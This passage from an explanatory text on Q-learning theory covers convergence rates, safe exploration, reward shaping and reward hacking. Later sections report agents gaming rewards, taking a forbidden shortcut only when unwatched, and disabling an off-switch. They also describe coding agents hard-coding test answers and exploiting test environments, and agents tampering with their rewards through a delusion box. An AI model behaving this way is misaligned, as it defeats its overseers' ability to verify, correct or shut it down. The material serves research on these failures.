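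The condition is sufficient but not necessary, because it guards against sequences of policies that learning may never produce. When it fails, the equation that linear Q-learning is meant to solve may have no solution or several. Calculating the matrices requires the transition probabilities, which a Q-learning agent doesn't have. The result also doesn't extend to neural networks.

### Long horizons

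Values can stay bounded and still be too inaccurate for a long task. If every one-step target has a small error b in the same direction, the errors add up through bootstrapping to b/(1 − γ), which is 100b at γ = 0.99 and 1,000b at γ = 0.999. If each ten-step target has the same error b, the total at γ = 0.99 is about 10b, because the learner bootstraps a tenth as often.

Park, Frans and colleagues (2025), in *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, tested whether more data could overcome this. They used *offline* learning, in which the agent learns from a fixed set of records and never acts during training. Overestimation is especially dangerous in this setting because the agent can't try an action it overrates and discover the error. To separate the effect of long horizons from that problem, they made sure the records covered the tasks widely, and they gave the agent exact descriptions of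 the state instead of images. The four tasks were simulated robot problems, such as moving eight cubes into place and steering a humanoid body through a giant maze. The datasets contained up to a billion transitions, a thousand times the usual size.

None of the four standard methods tested solved all the tasks, and all four failed completely on the cubes. Success rates often levelled off far below 100% as the data grew. A network with 591 million parameters, 35 times the normal size, helped on some tasks but didn't solve the problem, and neither did changes to learning rates, batch sizes and network designs.

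Only shortening the horizon helped across the tasks. Replacing one-step targets with n-step returns, similar to what Thrun and Schwartz had suggested in 1993, raised the final success rate and made extra data more useful. Park and colleagues got the best results with their method SHARSA, which combines Sarsa with imitation of the recorded behaviour and uses a separate level to choose intermediate goals.

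Accumulated error in the values explains at most part of the failures. One of the four standard methods only imitates the records and another doesn't use TD learning, yet both failed on the cubes. Park and colleagues argue that long tasks also make the policy itself harder to learn, because the link between a state and its best action becomes more complicated. The method without TD learning did much better than the others in the maze, which fits their account of accumulated error.

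The essay *Q-learning is not yet scalable*, based on the same study, puts Q-learning's present limit at roughly a hundred meaningful decisions. It notes that n-step returns and intermediate goals shorten the horizon only by a constant factor, so the problem would return in a long enough task. It also notes that the best-known successes of reinforcement learning, from board games to language models, have mostly come from on-policy methods. Those methods need new experience from the current policy throughout training, which is quick to collect in a simulator but can take months on a physical robot.

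## The amount and danger of the experience required, from 1997

The early proofs guarantee that Q-learning's table ends up correct but put no limit on how long this takes. In 1997 researchers began to work out how much experience the agent needs. The amount depends heavily on the step sizes, the discount factor and how often the agent tries its least familiar action. The calculations also assume that the agent can survive whatever it tries, which is unrealistic when some mistakes are permanent.

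### Step sizes and speed

In 1997 Szepesvari, in *The Asymptotic Convergence-Rate of Q-learning*, proved a bound on how slowly the errors can shrink. He assumed that a fixed random process picks the states and actions, and that an entry's nth update has a step size of about 1/n. For γ above 1/2, the error after t steps then shrinks at least as fast as

1/t^(R(1−γ))

as long as R(1−γ) is below 1/2. R is the probability of the rarest combination of state and action, divided by the probability of the commonest.

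If all combinations are equally common, R is 1. At γ = 0.9 the exponent is then 0.1, and halving the bound takes about a thousand (2¹⁰) times as much experience. If the most common combination turns up ten times as often as the rarest, the exponent is 0.01 and halving the bound takes about 10³⁰ times as much. Szepesvari didn't think the bound was the tightest possible. He also noted that the bound's conditions fail if the agent gradually stops taking inferior actions, because R then falls to zero, but he expected the same rates to hold.

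Even-Dar and Mansour (2003), in *Learning Rates for Q-learning*, proved that with step sizes of 1/t the time Q-learning requires can grow exponentially with 1/(1−γ). They gave a simple example in which it does, so the slowness is real and not just a weakness of the proof. With step sizes of 1/t^ω, where ω is between 1/2 and 1, the time grows only as a power of 1/(1−γ).

A state with a single action shows why. The action leads back to the same state and never earns a reward, so its correct value is 0, but its entry starts at 1. Each target is γ times the current entry, so an update with step size α removes only a fraction α(1−γ) of the error. The table gives the number of updates needed to reduce the entry to 0.1.

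| Step size on the nth update | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/(n+1) | 15 billion | about 10¹⁰⁰ |
| 1/(n+1)^0.8 | 5,900 | 230 million |
| 1/(1 + (1−γ)n) | 90 | 900 |

Step sizes of 1/(n+1) have an infinite sum, as the convergence theorem requires, but the first million add up to only about 13. The schedule in the last row adapts to the problem by shrinking the step size more slowly when the horizon is longer.

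The step size is shrunk to reduce noise, and this example has none. *Non-Asymptotic Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Algorithms* describes the trade-off in choosing a step size. A constant step size removes the starting error fastest but leaves permanent noise. Step sizes proportional to 1/n can give the best overall rate, but if the constant multiplying 1/n is too small, convergence can be arbitrarily slow. Step sizes of 1/n^ω converge more slowly than a well-chosen 1/n schedule but are much less sensitive to that constant. The right constant for Q-learning depends partly on how often the rarest combination occurs, which the agent may not know in advance.

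### The fourth power

Li, Cai and colleagues (2021), in *Is Q-Learning Minimax Optimal?*, settled how the requirement grows when a simulator supplies one fresh sample for every state and action in each round. With rewards between 0 and 1, Q-learning can bring every entry within ε of its correct value using about

(number of states × number of actions) / ((1−γ)⁴ε²)

samples, leaving out constants and logarithms. They also found a task on which it can't escape the fourth power. The best possible method needs only the third power, and methods that first estimate the transition probabilities achieve it.

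Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 raises 1/(1−γ) from 10 to 100, so the number of samples required rises about 10,000-fold for Q-learning and about 1,000-fold for the best possible method. Part of the increase comes from requiring the same absolute accuracy when values can be as large as 100 instead of 10. But even if the permitted error also grows tenfold, from 1 to 10, Li and colleagues' guarantee still requires about a thousand times as many samples.

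Their hard task has four states and uses the overestimation that Thrun and Schwartz described in 1993. In one state the agent has two identical actions. At γ = 0.9, each gives a reward of 1 and has a 3.7% chance of sending the agent to a state that gives no further reward. Q-learning values the first state by the larger of its two action estimates, so noise in them inflates that value. TD learning takes no maximum, and the experience it needs grows only with the third power of 1/(1−γ). The maximum adds another factor of 1/(1−γ) for Q-learning.

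Martin Wainwright had suspected the fourth power from numerical experiments in 2019, when the best proofs gave only the fifth. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) credits Li and colleagues with the first formal lower bound for Q-learning. It covers constant step sizes and schedules like the one in the last row of the table above.

An agent outside a simulator doesn't get a sample of every combination of state and action in each round. For a single long run under a fixed policy, Li and colleagues replace the number of table entries in their formula with 1/μ, where μ is the share of steps spent on the least-tried combination. Suppose a state takes up 1% of the agent's time, and the agent tries an unpopular action there one time in twenty. Then 1/μ is at least 2,000, even if the table has only a few dozen entries. Li and colleagues also add a term for the time it takes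 the agent's state to become nearly independent of where it started. The result assumes that the agent keeps returning to every part of its world.

### The reward lost while learning

These bounds measure errors in the table, not the reward that the agent collects while it learns. *Mixing Regularization for Average-Reward Q-Learning and Q-Planning* (2026) notes this limitation in its own analysis. The reward lost during learning is usually measured by *regret*, the total shortfall compared with acting optimally.

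Singh, Chandak and colleagues (2026), in *Regret and Sample Complexity of Online Q-Learning via Concentration of Stochastic Approximation*, proved the first regret bound for ordinary discounted Q-learning that chooses its own actions and adds no bonus for unfamiliar ones. They used a smoothed version of ε-greedy exploration that fades over time. Over N steps, regret grows no faster than about N^0.9, so the average loss per step falls at least as fast as about 1/N^0.1. Halving the bound on average loss takes about a thousand times as many steps. Regret bounds for methods that add such bonuses grow roughly as √N, so halving the bound on their average loss takes only about four times as many.

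They also analysed *softmax* exploration, in which the agent chooses actions with higher entries more often but gives every action some chance. When the best action is only slightly better than the next, the bound is almost proportional to N, and a bound proportional to N would allow the average loss never to fall.

For a constant step size α, a standard argument shows that each step multiplies the error by at most 1 − αd(1−γ), apart from noise, where d is the frequency of the rarest state-action combination. With α = 0.1, d = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, halving the error takes up to about 6,900 steps, and at γ = 0.99 about 69,000. *Switching Theory for Q-Learning* (Lee, 2026) replaces this factor with the joint spectral radius, which Lee and Lim used for linear function approximation. For a table, it equals the rate of the slowest single policy, and a computer can calculate it to any accuracy without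 listing all the policies. The resulting bound can be tighter than the standard one, but calculating it requires the transition probabilities.

Lee's *Sign-Separated Asymmetric Finite-Time Error Analysis of Q-Learning*, also from 2026, gives separate error bounds for entries that are too high and entries that are too low. The bound for overestimates can shrink more slowly than the bound for underestimates. Lee constructed examples in which the overestimates themselves shrink more slowly, but the difference between the two upper bounds doesn't prove that this happens in every run.

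### Habits on Watkins's grid

How an agent explores also determines which mistakes it corrects first. Watkins's memoir, *Reinforcement Learning*, includes two pictures of Q-learning halfway through a task on a 500-by-500 grid. The agent has to reach a small target while avoiding a long puddle where every reward is negative. Each time it succeeds, the program moves it to a random square. The agent explores with ε = 0.1, and its initial values are too low.

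One picture shows the learned values, which spread slowly backwards from the target. The agent's random exploration carries them further along some routes than others, so the region they cover has uneven fingers at its edge. The other picture shows how often the agent has visited each square. In the middle of the grid, where it already knows how to reach the target, the agent keeps to a few paths that aren't the best ones. Watkins calls these "path habits".

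The low starting values help to explain the habits. Once a path has led to the target, its squares have higher entries than the untried squares beside it, so the agent repeats the path and raises those entries further. If the agent can move in four directions, the chance of each random sideways step is 1 in 40, and the chance of three in a row is 1 in 64,000. If the entries in neighbouring squares also lead the agent back to the path, it will rarely get far enough away to discover a shortcut.

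High starting values would break the habits on this grid, but Watkins rejects them for larger worlds because they cause too much exploration. This is why he says that reinforcement learning provides only "half an algorithm". The update determines what the agent learns from an experience, and something else has to determine which experiences it seeks. The theorems mostly assume that the agent tries everything often enough, which leaves the choice of experiences to the designer.

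### Mistakes that cannot be undone

An agent that tries every action will also try the ones that destroy it. In cliff walking, a simulated agent can fall hundreds of times and still learn, but a single fall may destroy a real robot.

Suppose an agent repeatedly reaches a state with one harmless action and one fatal one, and already rates the harmless action higher. With ε fixed at 0.1, it has a 5% chance of choosing the fatal action on each visit, and 0.6% of such agents survive a hundred visits. With ε = 0.5/n on the nth visit, the schedule that satisfied the conditions for Sarsa, 2.6% survive a million visits, and in the long run none do. With ε = 0.5/n², about 64% survive forever, but that schedule explores too little for the theorem to apply.

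Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) proved a much more general result in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*. It covers agents that learn to behave optimally in every environment whose probabilities a computer can calculate, including environments with hidden or endlessly changing states. "Optimally" here means as well as possible from the agent's present position, so an agent stuck in a trap counts as optimal if nothing it could do would improve its situation.

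They argue that if such an agent tried some course of action only a finite number of times, say nine, another possible environment could behave identically up to then but pay the maximum reward forever after the tenth try. The agent's experience would be the same in both environments, so it would make the same choices and never collect that reward. It would therefore not become optimal in the second environment, which contradicts the starting assumption. So the agent must try every computable course of action again and again, for any number of steps, whenever the opportunity keeps recurring.

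If one of those courses has at least a one-in-a-thousand chance of destroying the agent each time, the agent's chance of surviving 10,000 tries is at most about 0.005%, and it approaches zero as the tries continue. According to the theorem, with probability one, the agent either gets destroyed or eventually loses any recurring opportunity to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome "incapacitated". They reason that a capable agent in the real world nearly always has the means to destroy itself, much as a patient in a psychiatric hospital could misuse a pen.

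That label is the weakest part of the argument. An agent that built a sturdy railing along every cliff would also be unable to fall, but few people would call it disabled. Cohen and colleagues concede that under any particular definition, destruction could become impossible for reasons other than real incapacity. Their proof also assumes that the true environment never offers nearly maximal reward forever, because an agent that found such a reward could safely stop exploring. This assumption matters less, since all the existing agents of this kind that they discuss try everything anyway.

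The demand that an agent succeed in every computable environment accounts for more of the danger. One of the researchers wondered as a child whether he could fly by jumping from high enough. He never tried it, so in a world where it was true, he would have missed out forever. People accept that possible loss because they think such worlds are very unlikely, and an agent that weighs possibilities by their probability can do the same.

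Cohen and colleagues give an example in which a safe action always pays 0.5, while another pays 0 until some unknown moment and 1 from then on. The agent initially assigns a 50% probability to this moment never coming and 25% to its having already come. At γ = 0.9, on a scale where receiving 1 forever is worth 1, trying the unknown action once is worth at least 0.59, compared with 0.5 for always playing safe. If the agent tries again at step 100 and receives 0, the probability that the moment never comes rises to at least 99%. Another try is then worth at most 0.46, so the agent stops exploring. Stopping is sensible given the information it has, even though it would miss a change at step 200.

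The theorem doesn't directly cover ordinary Q-learning, which can fail in environments that aren't Markov. But Q-learning has the same problem, because it also has to try everything. Most proofs avoid the problem by assuming that the agent can get from any state to any other, and so can recover from every mistake. Cohen and colleagues object that an algorithm designed under this assumption may fail catastrophically where the assumption doesn't hold.

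### Safer ways to learn

A simulator lets the agent make mistakes without doing harm, and developers of self-driving cars use this approach. But somebody has to model the dangers correctly beforehand. If the simulated road never freezes, the agent will not learn how to drive on ice. Li and colleagues' formula also shows why a long-horizon task may need an enormous number of simulated steps.

Learning from recorded data avoids new mistakes during training, but it leaves overestimated values uncorrected. Pessimistic methods therefore lower an action's value when there is little evidence for it. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the agent subtracts 1/√n from the average of n records. An action with 100 records averaging 0.6 scores 0.5, while an action with one record of 1 scores 0. An agent that compared only the averages would choose the action with the single lucky record.

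Cohen and colleagues list a related approach that uses the records to estimate a range of possible transition probabilities, then chooses the policy with the best worst-case result. With either approach, the agent passes over good actions that nobody has tried often enough, and it can confirm that an action is disastrous only if someone has already suffered the disaster. Park and colleagues showed in 2025, using long robot tasks, that larger sets of records don't remove every difficulty.

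Designers can also restrict exploration directly. One rule allows only actions that will probably let the agent return to its current state, and another allows only actions that will probably lead to states like those it has already seen. To apply either rule, the agent must already know something about the consequences of its actions. The first rule also excludes beneficial actions that can't be undone, and the second relies on a measure of similarity that can miss a small but important difference, such as one more step towards a cliff. Cohen and colleagues compare safe exploration to childhood, when parents try to arrange a child's surroundings so that the child may break an arm but not a neck.

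Cohen and colleagues proposed an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor. Mentee assigns a probability to each possible environment and each policy the mentor might have. It hands over control more often when it expects to learn more from the mentor's actions, and otherwise takes the action it currently estimates is best. Because it starts with a finite amount of uncertainty, it has only a finite amount to learn. They proved that its probability of handing over control falls to zero and that in the long run it does at least as well as the mentor. The proof assumes that the mentor's true policy is among those Mentee considers and that the agent's horizon doesn't keep growing.

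A simplified version of Mentee ran on a ten-by-ten grid with walls, reward dispensers and traps that, once entered, gave a reward of −30 on every step forever. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 simulations, Mentee earned more on average than the mentor and more than three agents that explored on their own until they fell into traps. It handed control to the mentor on about 7% of steps. The test was small and its mentor never made a fatal mistake, and a full version of Mentee would need far too much computation for any realistic problem.

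Mentee is also safe only while the mentor is in control. When it acts on its own beliefs, it may misjudge an unfamiliar situation and destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues think it would be better, where possible, for the mentor to watch the agent and block dangerous actions. They doubt that this is always possible, because a person may avoid a dangerous sequence of actions by never thinking of it, and then fail to recognise the danger when the agent begins it.

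## Writing a reward function, from 1998

An agent that gets all the experience it needs, survives it, and learns correct values has found the best policy for the reward as written. The convergence theorems apply to that reward whether or not it matches what the designer wanted, so more learning will not correct a mistake in it. A strong learner will probably find a mistake that a weak one might miss, and will build its behaviour around the mistake if doing so earns more reward.

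### The bicycle

*Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998) used Sarsa with eligibility traces to teach an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and then ride it to a goal. *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* (Randløv, 1998), a Danish magazine article, describes the balancing task. The agent's inputs were how far the bicycle leaned, how the lean was changing, and the angle and speed of the handlebars. It could turn the handlebars or shift its weight, and its only feedback was a punishment for falling. In one run, the longest of the first 151 rides was seven metres. On average, the agent fell about 500 times before it could stay up for 1,000 seconds.

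Reaching a distant goal by luck is much harder than staying upright, so Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but didn't penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around its starting point. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quotes their explanation that "Such behavior was actually rewarded by the reinforcement function". The agent earned reward on the half of each circle that led towards the goal and received no penalty on the other half. It needed some skill to discover this, because a circle with a radius of 20 metres is about 126 metres round, and a rider that falls after seven metres never completes one.

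A simpler version shows how much the circling is worth. An agent stands ten steps from a goal on a straight path. It earns 1 for each step towards the goal, nothing for a step away, and an extra 10 for arriving, with γ = 0.99. Going straight there returns 18.7. Stepping forward and back forever earns 1 on every second step:

1 + γ² + γ⁴ + … = 1/(1 − γ²) ≈ 50

Even one step from the goal, the agent gets more reward by turning round, unless the reward for arriving is more than about 49. At γ = 0.999, that threshold rises to about 499. At γ = 0.95, the original reward of 10 is enough and the agent goes straight to the goal, so a designer who tested the reward function only with an agent that discounted future rewards this heavily would not notice the problem.

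### Extra rewards that cancel

Adding rewards along the way to speed up learning is called *reward shaping*. In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell found a form of it that can't change which policy is best. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its *potential*, and adds to each step's reward

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where s′ is the next state. Over a whole sequence of states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the discounted extras are

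[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The term γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so it cancels, as does every later term except the last. If the episode ends, the last term is zero because the final state has a potential of zero. If it never ends, discounting shrinks the last term to zero, provided the potentials are bounded. This leaves −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started. Every policy's return from that state changes by the same amount, so their ranking stays the same. Klassen notes that nearly optimal policies also stay nearly optimal, which matters because real learners rarely reach the exact optimum.

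In the path example, the potential could be minus the number of steps left to the goal. If the agent starts ten steps away, the extra rewards now add up to 10 whatever it does.

| Reward | Straight to the goal | Back and forth forever |
|---|---|---|
| 10 for arriving, nothing else | 9.1 | 0 |
| The same, plus 1 for each step forward | 18.7 | 50.3 |
| The same, plus the potential-based extra | 19.1 | 10.0 |

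The loop no longer gains anything over the direct route, and the difference between the two columns is again 9.1, as it was with the original reward.

A good potential is a rough guess at the value function. If Φ were equal to V\*, the agent could tell from a single step whether an action was a mistake, without tracing delayed rewards. Kevin Murphy's 2024 overview, *Reinforcement Learning*, cites a 2003 proof that, for a tabular learner, this kind of shaping is equivalent to starting with values equal to Φ. That makes the theorem less surprising, since Q-learning converges from any starting table.

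The theorem guarantees that potential-based extras won't change which behavior is best under the original reward, but it doesn't guarantee that the designer chose the right reward. If the agent gets the 10 for arriving at the wrong address, good shaping helps it get there sooner. Potential-based extras also can't add a new preference. A designer who wants the agent to avoid puddles has to put the penalty in the original reward, because if the potential is merely lower in puddles, the agent regains on leaving a puddle whatever it lost on entering.

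### What a single reward can express

Sutton's *reward hypothesis* holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximizing the expected sum of a single number received over time. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) tested a precise version of this, in which the reward depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. They defined a task as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of the sequences of states and actions that an agent might produce, and for each definition they found tasks that no such reward can express.

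One of their examples has two states and two actions, and the agent must choose each action in exactly one state. For instance, a robot might pass two rooms on every round and have to leave a parcel in exactly one of them, no matter which. For delivering only to the first room to beat delivering to neither, that delivery must add to the return, and the same is true of the second room. Because the robot passes both rooms whatever it does, the two gains add up, and delivering to both rooms beats delivering to one. The robot needs a state that records whether it has already made a delivery, much as Watkins's shopper needs one that records the contents of the basket.

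Such tasks are not rare. Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each of many tiny environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no matching reward, and the share of such sets grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) examines an environment with two states and four deterministic policies. There are 24 ways to rank the four policies from worst to best, but rewards can produce only 12 of these rankings.

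Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly which goals a reward can express. They treated a goal as a set of preferences between histories, including gambles between histories, and proved that a reward can reproduce the preferences if and only if they satisfy five axioms. Four are the standard axioms of rational choice:

- *completeness*: the person can compare any two options, even if only to call them equal;
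- *transitivity*: the preferences never run in a circle;
- *independence*: mixing both options with the same third outcome, at the same odds, doesn't change which one is better;
- *continuity*: for anything ranked between a better and a worse outcome, some gamble between those two is exactly as good.

The fifth axiom concerns time. Putting the same step before two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor γ between 0 and 1, which may depend on the step. An earlier step can therefore weaken or erase a preference, but not reverse it. The parcel task breaks this axiom because a delivery to the first room reverses the preference for a delivery to the second. Q-learning is more restrictive than the theorem because it uses a single fixed discount factor, while the theorem allows a different one for each step. Bowling and colleagues also provide a version of the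 theorem in Lean.

The continuity axiom matters for safety. If someone prefers a fast journey to a slow one, and a slow one to a fatal crash, the axiom requires that some small enough chance of a crash be worth taking for the faster journey. A designer who wants an absolute rule against that trade can't get it from a single reward, because even a very large penalty is outweighed when a crash is unlikely enough. Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, proved that several rewards used together can pick out any set of deterministic policies, apart from degenerate cases.

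### When one reward stands in for another

In practice designers seldom have the reward they really mean. They use a *proxy*, something easier to measure that usually goes along with it. Skalse and colleagues asked when that is safe. They called a proxy and a true reward *hackable* if there are two policies, π and π′, that the two rewards rank in opposite orders:

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

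J is a policy's expected return. If the proxy and the true reward never rank two policies in opposite orders, an agent that increases J under the proxy cannot decrease J under the true reward.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. If the owner rewards only the attic, the pair is hackable, because the robot gets more reward for cleaning the attic alone than for cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner values more. If the owner rewards the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen, no choice of rooms produces a conflict. Leaving rooms out is safe here as long as their total value is no more than that of any single room that remains.

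That safety disappears once the robot can act at random. A robot that always cleans the kitchen scores 0 under the proxy and 1 under the true reward. One that cleans the attic half the time and otherwise does nothing scores 0.5 under both, so the proxy ranks it above the first robot and the true reward ranks it below.

Skalse and colleagues proved that this is general. When the agent may choose any policy, including random ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same score. This is because a policy's return is a sum of how often it takes each action in each state, weighted by the rewards. Unless the two sets of weights point in the same direction, some small change in those frequencies raises one return and lowers the other. Restricting the agent to nearly optimal or nearly deterministic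 policies doesn't solve the problem, but a nontrivial unhackable proxy always exists if the agent must choose from a finite list of policies.

This is a severe standard, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge. It counts a dishwashing robot's reward as hackable if some policy would neglect the dishes and solve climate change, even though no robot will find that policy while learning to wash dishes. A hackable reward also won't always be hacked in practice. They cite experiments by Pan and others in which optimizing a deliberately imperfect proxy led to hacking in five of nine settings. In some cases the true reward rose with the proxy at first, then suddenly collapsed while the proxy kept rising, so early success was not evidence that the proxy was sound.

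*Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls the 2022 condition too restrictive and proposes a definition based on an existing *reference policy*. The proxy must correlate with the true reward on what that policy does, and hacking occurs if the policy that maximizes the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy. The bicycle's reward was hackable if the reference is a rider who wobbles roughly towards the goal, because that rider makes progress and sometimes arrives, while the rider that maximizes the proxy circles and never arrives. This definition seems closer to what people mean by hacking, but whether a proxy is hackable depends on the choice of reference policy. An agent that achieves only a small part of what it could also doesn't count as hacking, as long as it does better than the reference.

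### AI Safety Gridworlds

DeepMind (2020) had collected around 60 cases of what it calls specification gaming, in which behaviour satisfies an objective as literally stated without achieving the intended outcome. These cases show that specification gaming happens, but not how readily a standard learner does it. In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) built worlds of at most ten squares by ten to test this. Each world has a reward that the agent sees and a hidden *performance function* that scores how well the agent does what the designers wanted. They tested Rainbow, an improved DQN that learns off-policy, and A2C, an actor-critic method that learns on-policy.

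In four of the worlds, both learners collected high reward and scored badly on the hidden measure.

| World | What the reward leaves out | What both learners did |
|---|---|---|
| Boat race | Whether the boat gets round the track | Went back and forth over one marked tile |
| Side effects | Whether the agent can still move a box back | Ignored where the box ended up |
| Absent supervisor | A penalty of 30 for a forbidden shortcut, when nobody is watching | Took the shortcut only when nobody was watching |
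| Tomato watering | Whether the plants are really wet | Stood on a bucket square that made every plant look watered |

The boat race copies a case described in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions*, where an agent in a racing game went round in circles. The boat can loop for reward as the bicycle did, because it earns a reward of 3 whenever it enters a marked tile in the right direction and loses nothing for backing out. The tomato world is an early example of an agent altering what its reward depends on. The two learners behaved differently in a fifth world, which had an off-switch. A2C learned to disable the switch, while Rainbow was indifferent to it.

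In the remaining worlds, the visible reward was the right one, but the agents still had difficulty. In one, Leike and colleagues trained Rainbow and A2C agents for a million steps, then moved a bridge over a lake of lava by one square. Reaching the goal gave a reward of 50, minus 1 for each step, but Rainbow averaged −72.5 and A2C −78.5. Some agents ran straight into the lava, and others bumped against the same wall until time ran out. On an island where water destroys the robot, both learned the route but stepped into the water more than 100 times while learning.

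A world with whisky and gold shows the same difference between Q-learning and Sarsa as the cliff example. Drinking the whisky gives a reward of 5 but makes 90% of the agent's later actions random, so it struggles to reach the gold, which gives a reward of 50. Rainbow drank the whisky because Q-learning's values don't account for the agent's own random actions. When a Sarsa update replaced the Q-learning one, Rainbow learned to avoid the whisky.

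Leike and colleagues ran each learner 20 times and dropped the worst quarter of the runs, which raises the scores, so poor training doesn't explain the failures on the hidden measure. They concede that the test can look unfair, because the agent never sees that measure. But they argue that such situations are likely to arise in real systems where safety matters, and that some algorithms can lead an agent to the right behaviour even if its initial reward is wrong. They suggest approaches including a general bias towards reversible actions and asking people for feedback. They also draw a distinction that helps in deciding what to work on. An agent that handles lava badly loses reward and so has a reason to improve, while an agent with a faulty reward has no reason to correct it.

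### Coding agents and their tests

Language models that write software now learn from similar rewards. According to *Coding or Cheating?* (2026), developers mostly train and evaluate these agents by giving them a program and a description of what to change, then running hidden tests on the result. They count the task as solved if the tests pass, which is a proxy for the software working.

*SpecBench* (2026) measures the gap between passing tests and doing the task as specified. Each task has a written specification, visible tests that check one feature at a time, and held-out tests that combine the same features as a real user would. An honest solution should pass both sets, so the benchmark uses the difference between the two pass rates to measure hacking. Every frontier agent passed nearly all the visible tests, but gaps remained on the held-out tests. One agent, asked to write a compiler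 (a program that translates code into a form the computer can run), produced 2,900 lines built around a lookup table of the test inputs. Other gaps came from features that worked alone but failed in combination, which may just be poor engineering.

The rates depend heavily on what the investigators count. *EvilGenie* (2025) tested three commercial coding agents on a set of problems, 145 of which had unambiguous instructions. None of the agents tampered with the test file on those 145, but all three hacked some of them in other ways, which a check for edited tests alone would have missed. These other hacks were far more common when the instructions were ambiguous.

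In these studies, more capable models did not always exploit bad rewards more. In *SpecBench* the smaller models had the larger gaps, and in *EvilGenie* Anthropic's reasoning models hacked less as they became more capable. A likely reason is that stronger models can more often earn the reward honestly, though they still have an incentive to cheat on hard tasks. *Coding or Cheating?* tested hard problems and found that frontier models tended to obtain the answer instead of deriving it. Some recognized that they were in a test environment and kept exploiting it.

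### Checking a reward before training

The easiest check is to calculate, before training, the return of a few degenerate policies, such as standing still, going round in circles or ending the episode at once, and compare it with the return of the intended behaviour. A few lines of arithmetic would have exposed the flaw in the bicycle's reward and in the 1985 penalty that encouraged the pole-balancer to crash. Extra rewards can be checked more systematically. Without discounting, potential-based extra rewards add up to zero around any closed path, so a loop with a positive total is a warning.

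A designer can use arithmetic to check only the behaviours that somebody has thought of. Few designers would have thought of cartwheeling, but Skalse and colleagues mention a simulated running robot that learned to do it and scored so far above earlier agents that it broke the simulator.

Abel and colleagues devised an algorithm that checks exactly, for small environments, whether any reward function favours the policies a designer finds acceptable. The designer supplies a complete model of the environment and a list of acceptable policies. The algorithm calculates how often each of those policies visits each state, and does the same for every variant that differs from an acceptable policy by a single action. It then looks for rewards that make the acceptable policies equally good and better than all these variants. These conditions form a set of linear inequalities, which a computer can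 solve in polynomial time. The algorithm either returns a suitable reward function or correctly reports that none exists.

The test was a four-by-three grid with a goal, a fire and a 35% chance of slipping sideways on each move. The two acceptable policies were extremely cautious near the fire. Q-learning soon learned one of them from the calculated reward. The usual reward of 1 for the goal and −1 for the fire makes other policies optimal, so Q-learning settled on behaviour that didn't quite match either acceptable policy.

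To get this certainty, the designer must already know the environment's probabilities and which policies are acceptable, and a designer who knows all that has little need for a learner. The guarantee also applies only to the environment that was checked. Abel and colleagues proved that a task can have a suitable reward in each of two environments even when no single reward works in both, so a reward that passes the check in a simulator may fail outside it.

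For larger systems, Skalse and colleagues recommend using a learned reward to produce a policy in a controlled setting, then validating the policy itself before deployment. Held-out tests like those in *SpecBench* do this for code. But as Leike and colleagues point out, tests can reveal a problem but can't rule one out. Their agents in the supervisor world would have passed any inspection, because they took the shortcut only when the supervisor was away.

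## Rewards the agent can alter, from 2011

Every check on a reward function depends on the function staying as the designer wrote it. A Markov decision process also treats the rewards as a fixed part of the task, and the agent can influence only which of them it collects. In a real machine, the reward is usually a number that a program calculates from sensor readings and stores in memory. Because the program, sensors and memory are physical, an agent with enough freedom of action may be able to alter them.

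Suppose the fisher's rewards come from a ledger at the harbour. A sale to the dealer adds a 1, but the fisher can also write in a 10. Q-learning treats writing in the ledger as an action like any other. If the fisher keeps trying every action, the table will correctly show that writing 10s brings the largest return, and the fisher will stop selling fish. Interfering with the process that produces the reward is called *reward tampering* or *wireheading*. The second name recalls a 1954 experiment in which rats kept pressing a button that stimulated their brains through an electrode, and forgot to eat and sleep.

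### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau imagined a "delusion box", a device that sits between an agent and the world. At first it passes every observation through unchanged, but the agent can program it to replace any observation with another. Their agents are variants of AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every environment a computer could simulate. No real computer could run them, but they show what an agent would do if its learning had no practical limits.

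| Agent | What it maximizes | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | The reward it observes, from 0 to 1 | Sets the reward to 1 |
| Goal-seeking | Reaching a goal, judged from its observations | Shows itself the observations that count as success |
| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of its next observation | Feeds itself a predictable sequence |
| Knowledge-seeking | What it learns about its environment | Makes no consistent use of it |

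The argument for the first agent takes a few lines. Let p be the probability it gives to the box existing, and r̄ the average reward it expects if the box exists and it leaves the box alone. Programming the box is worth at least p per step. Leaving it alone is worth at most pr̄ + (1 − p), even if everything goes perfectly when there is no box. The agent will therefore use the box, at the latest, once

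p > 1/(2 − r̄)

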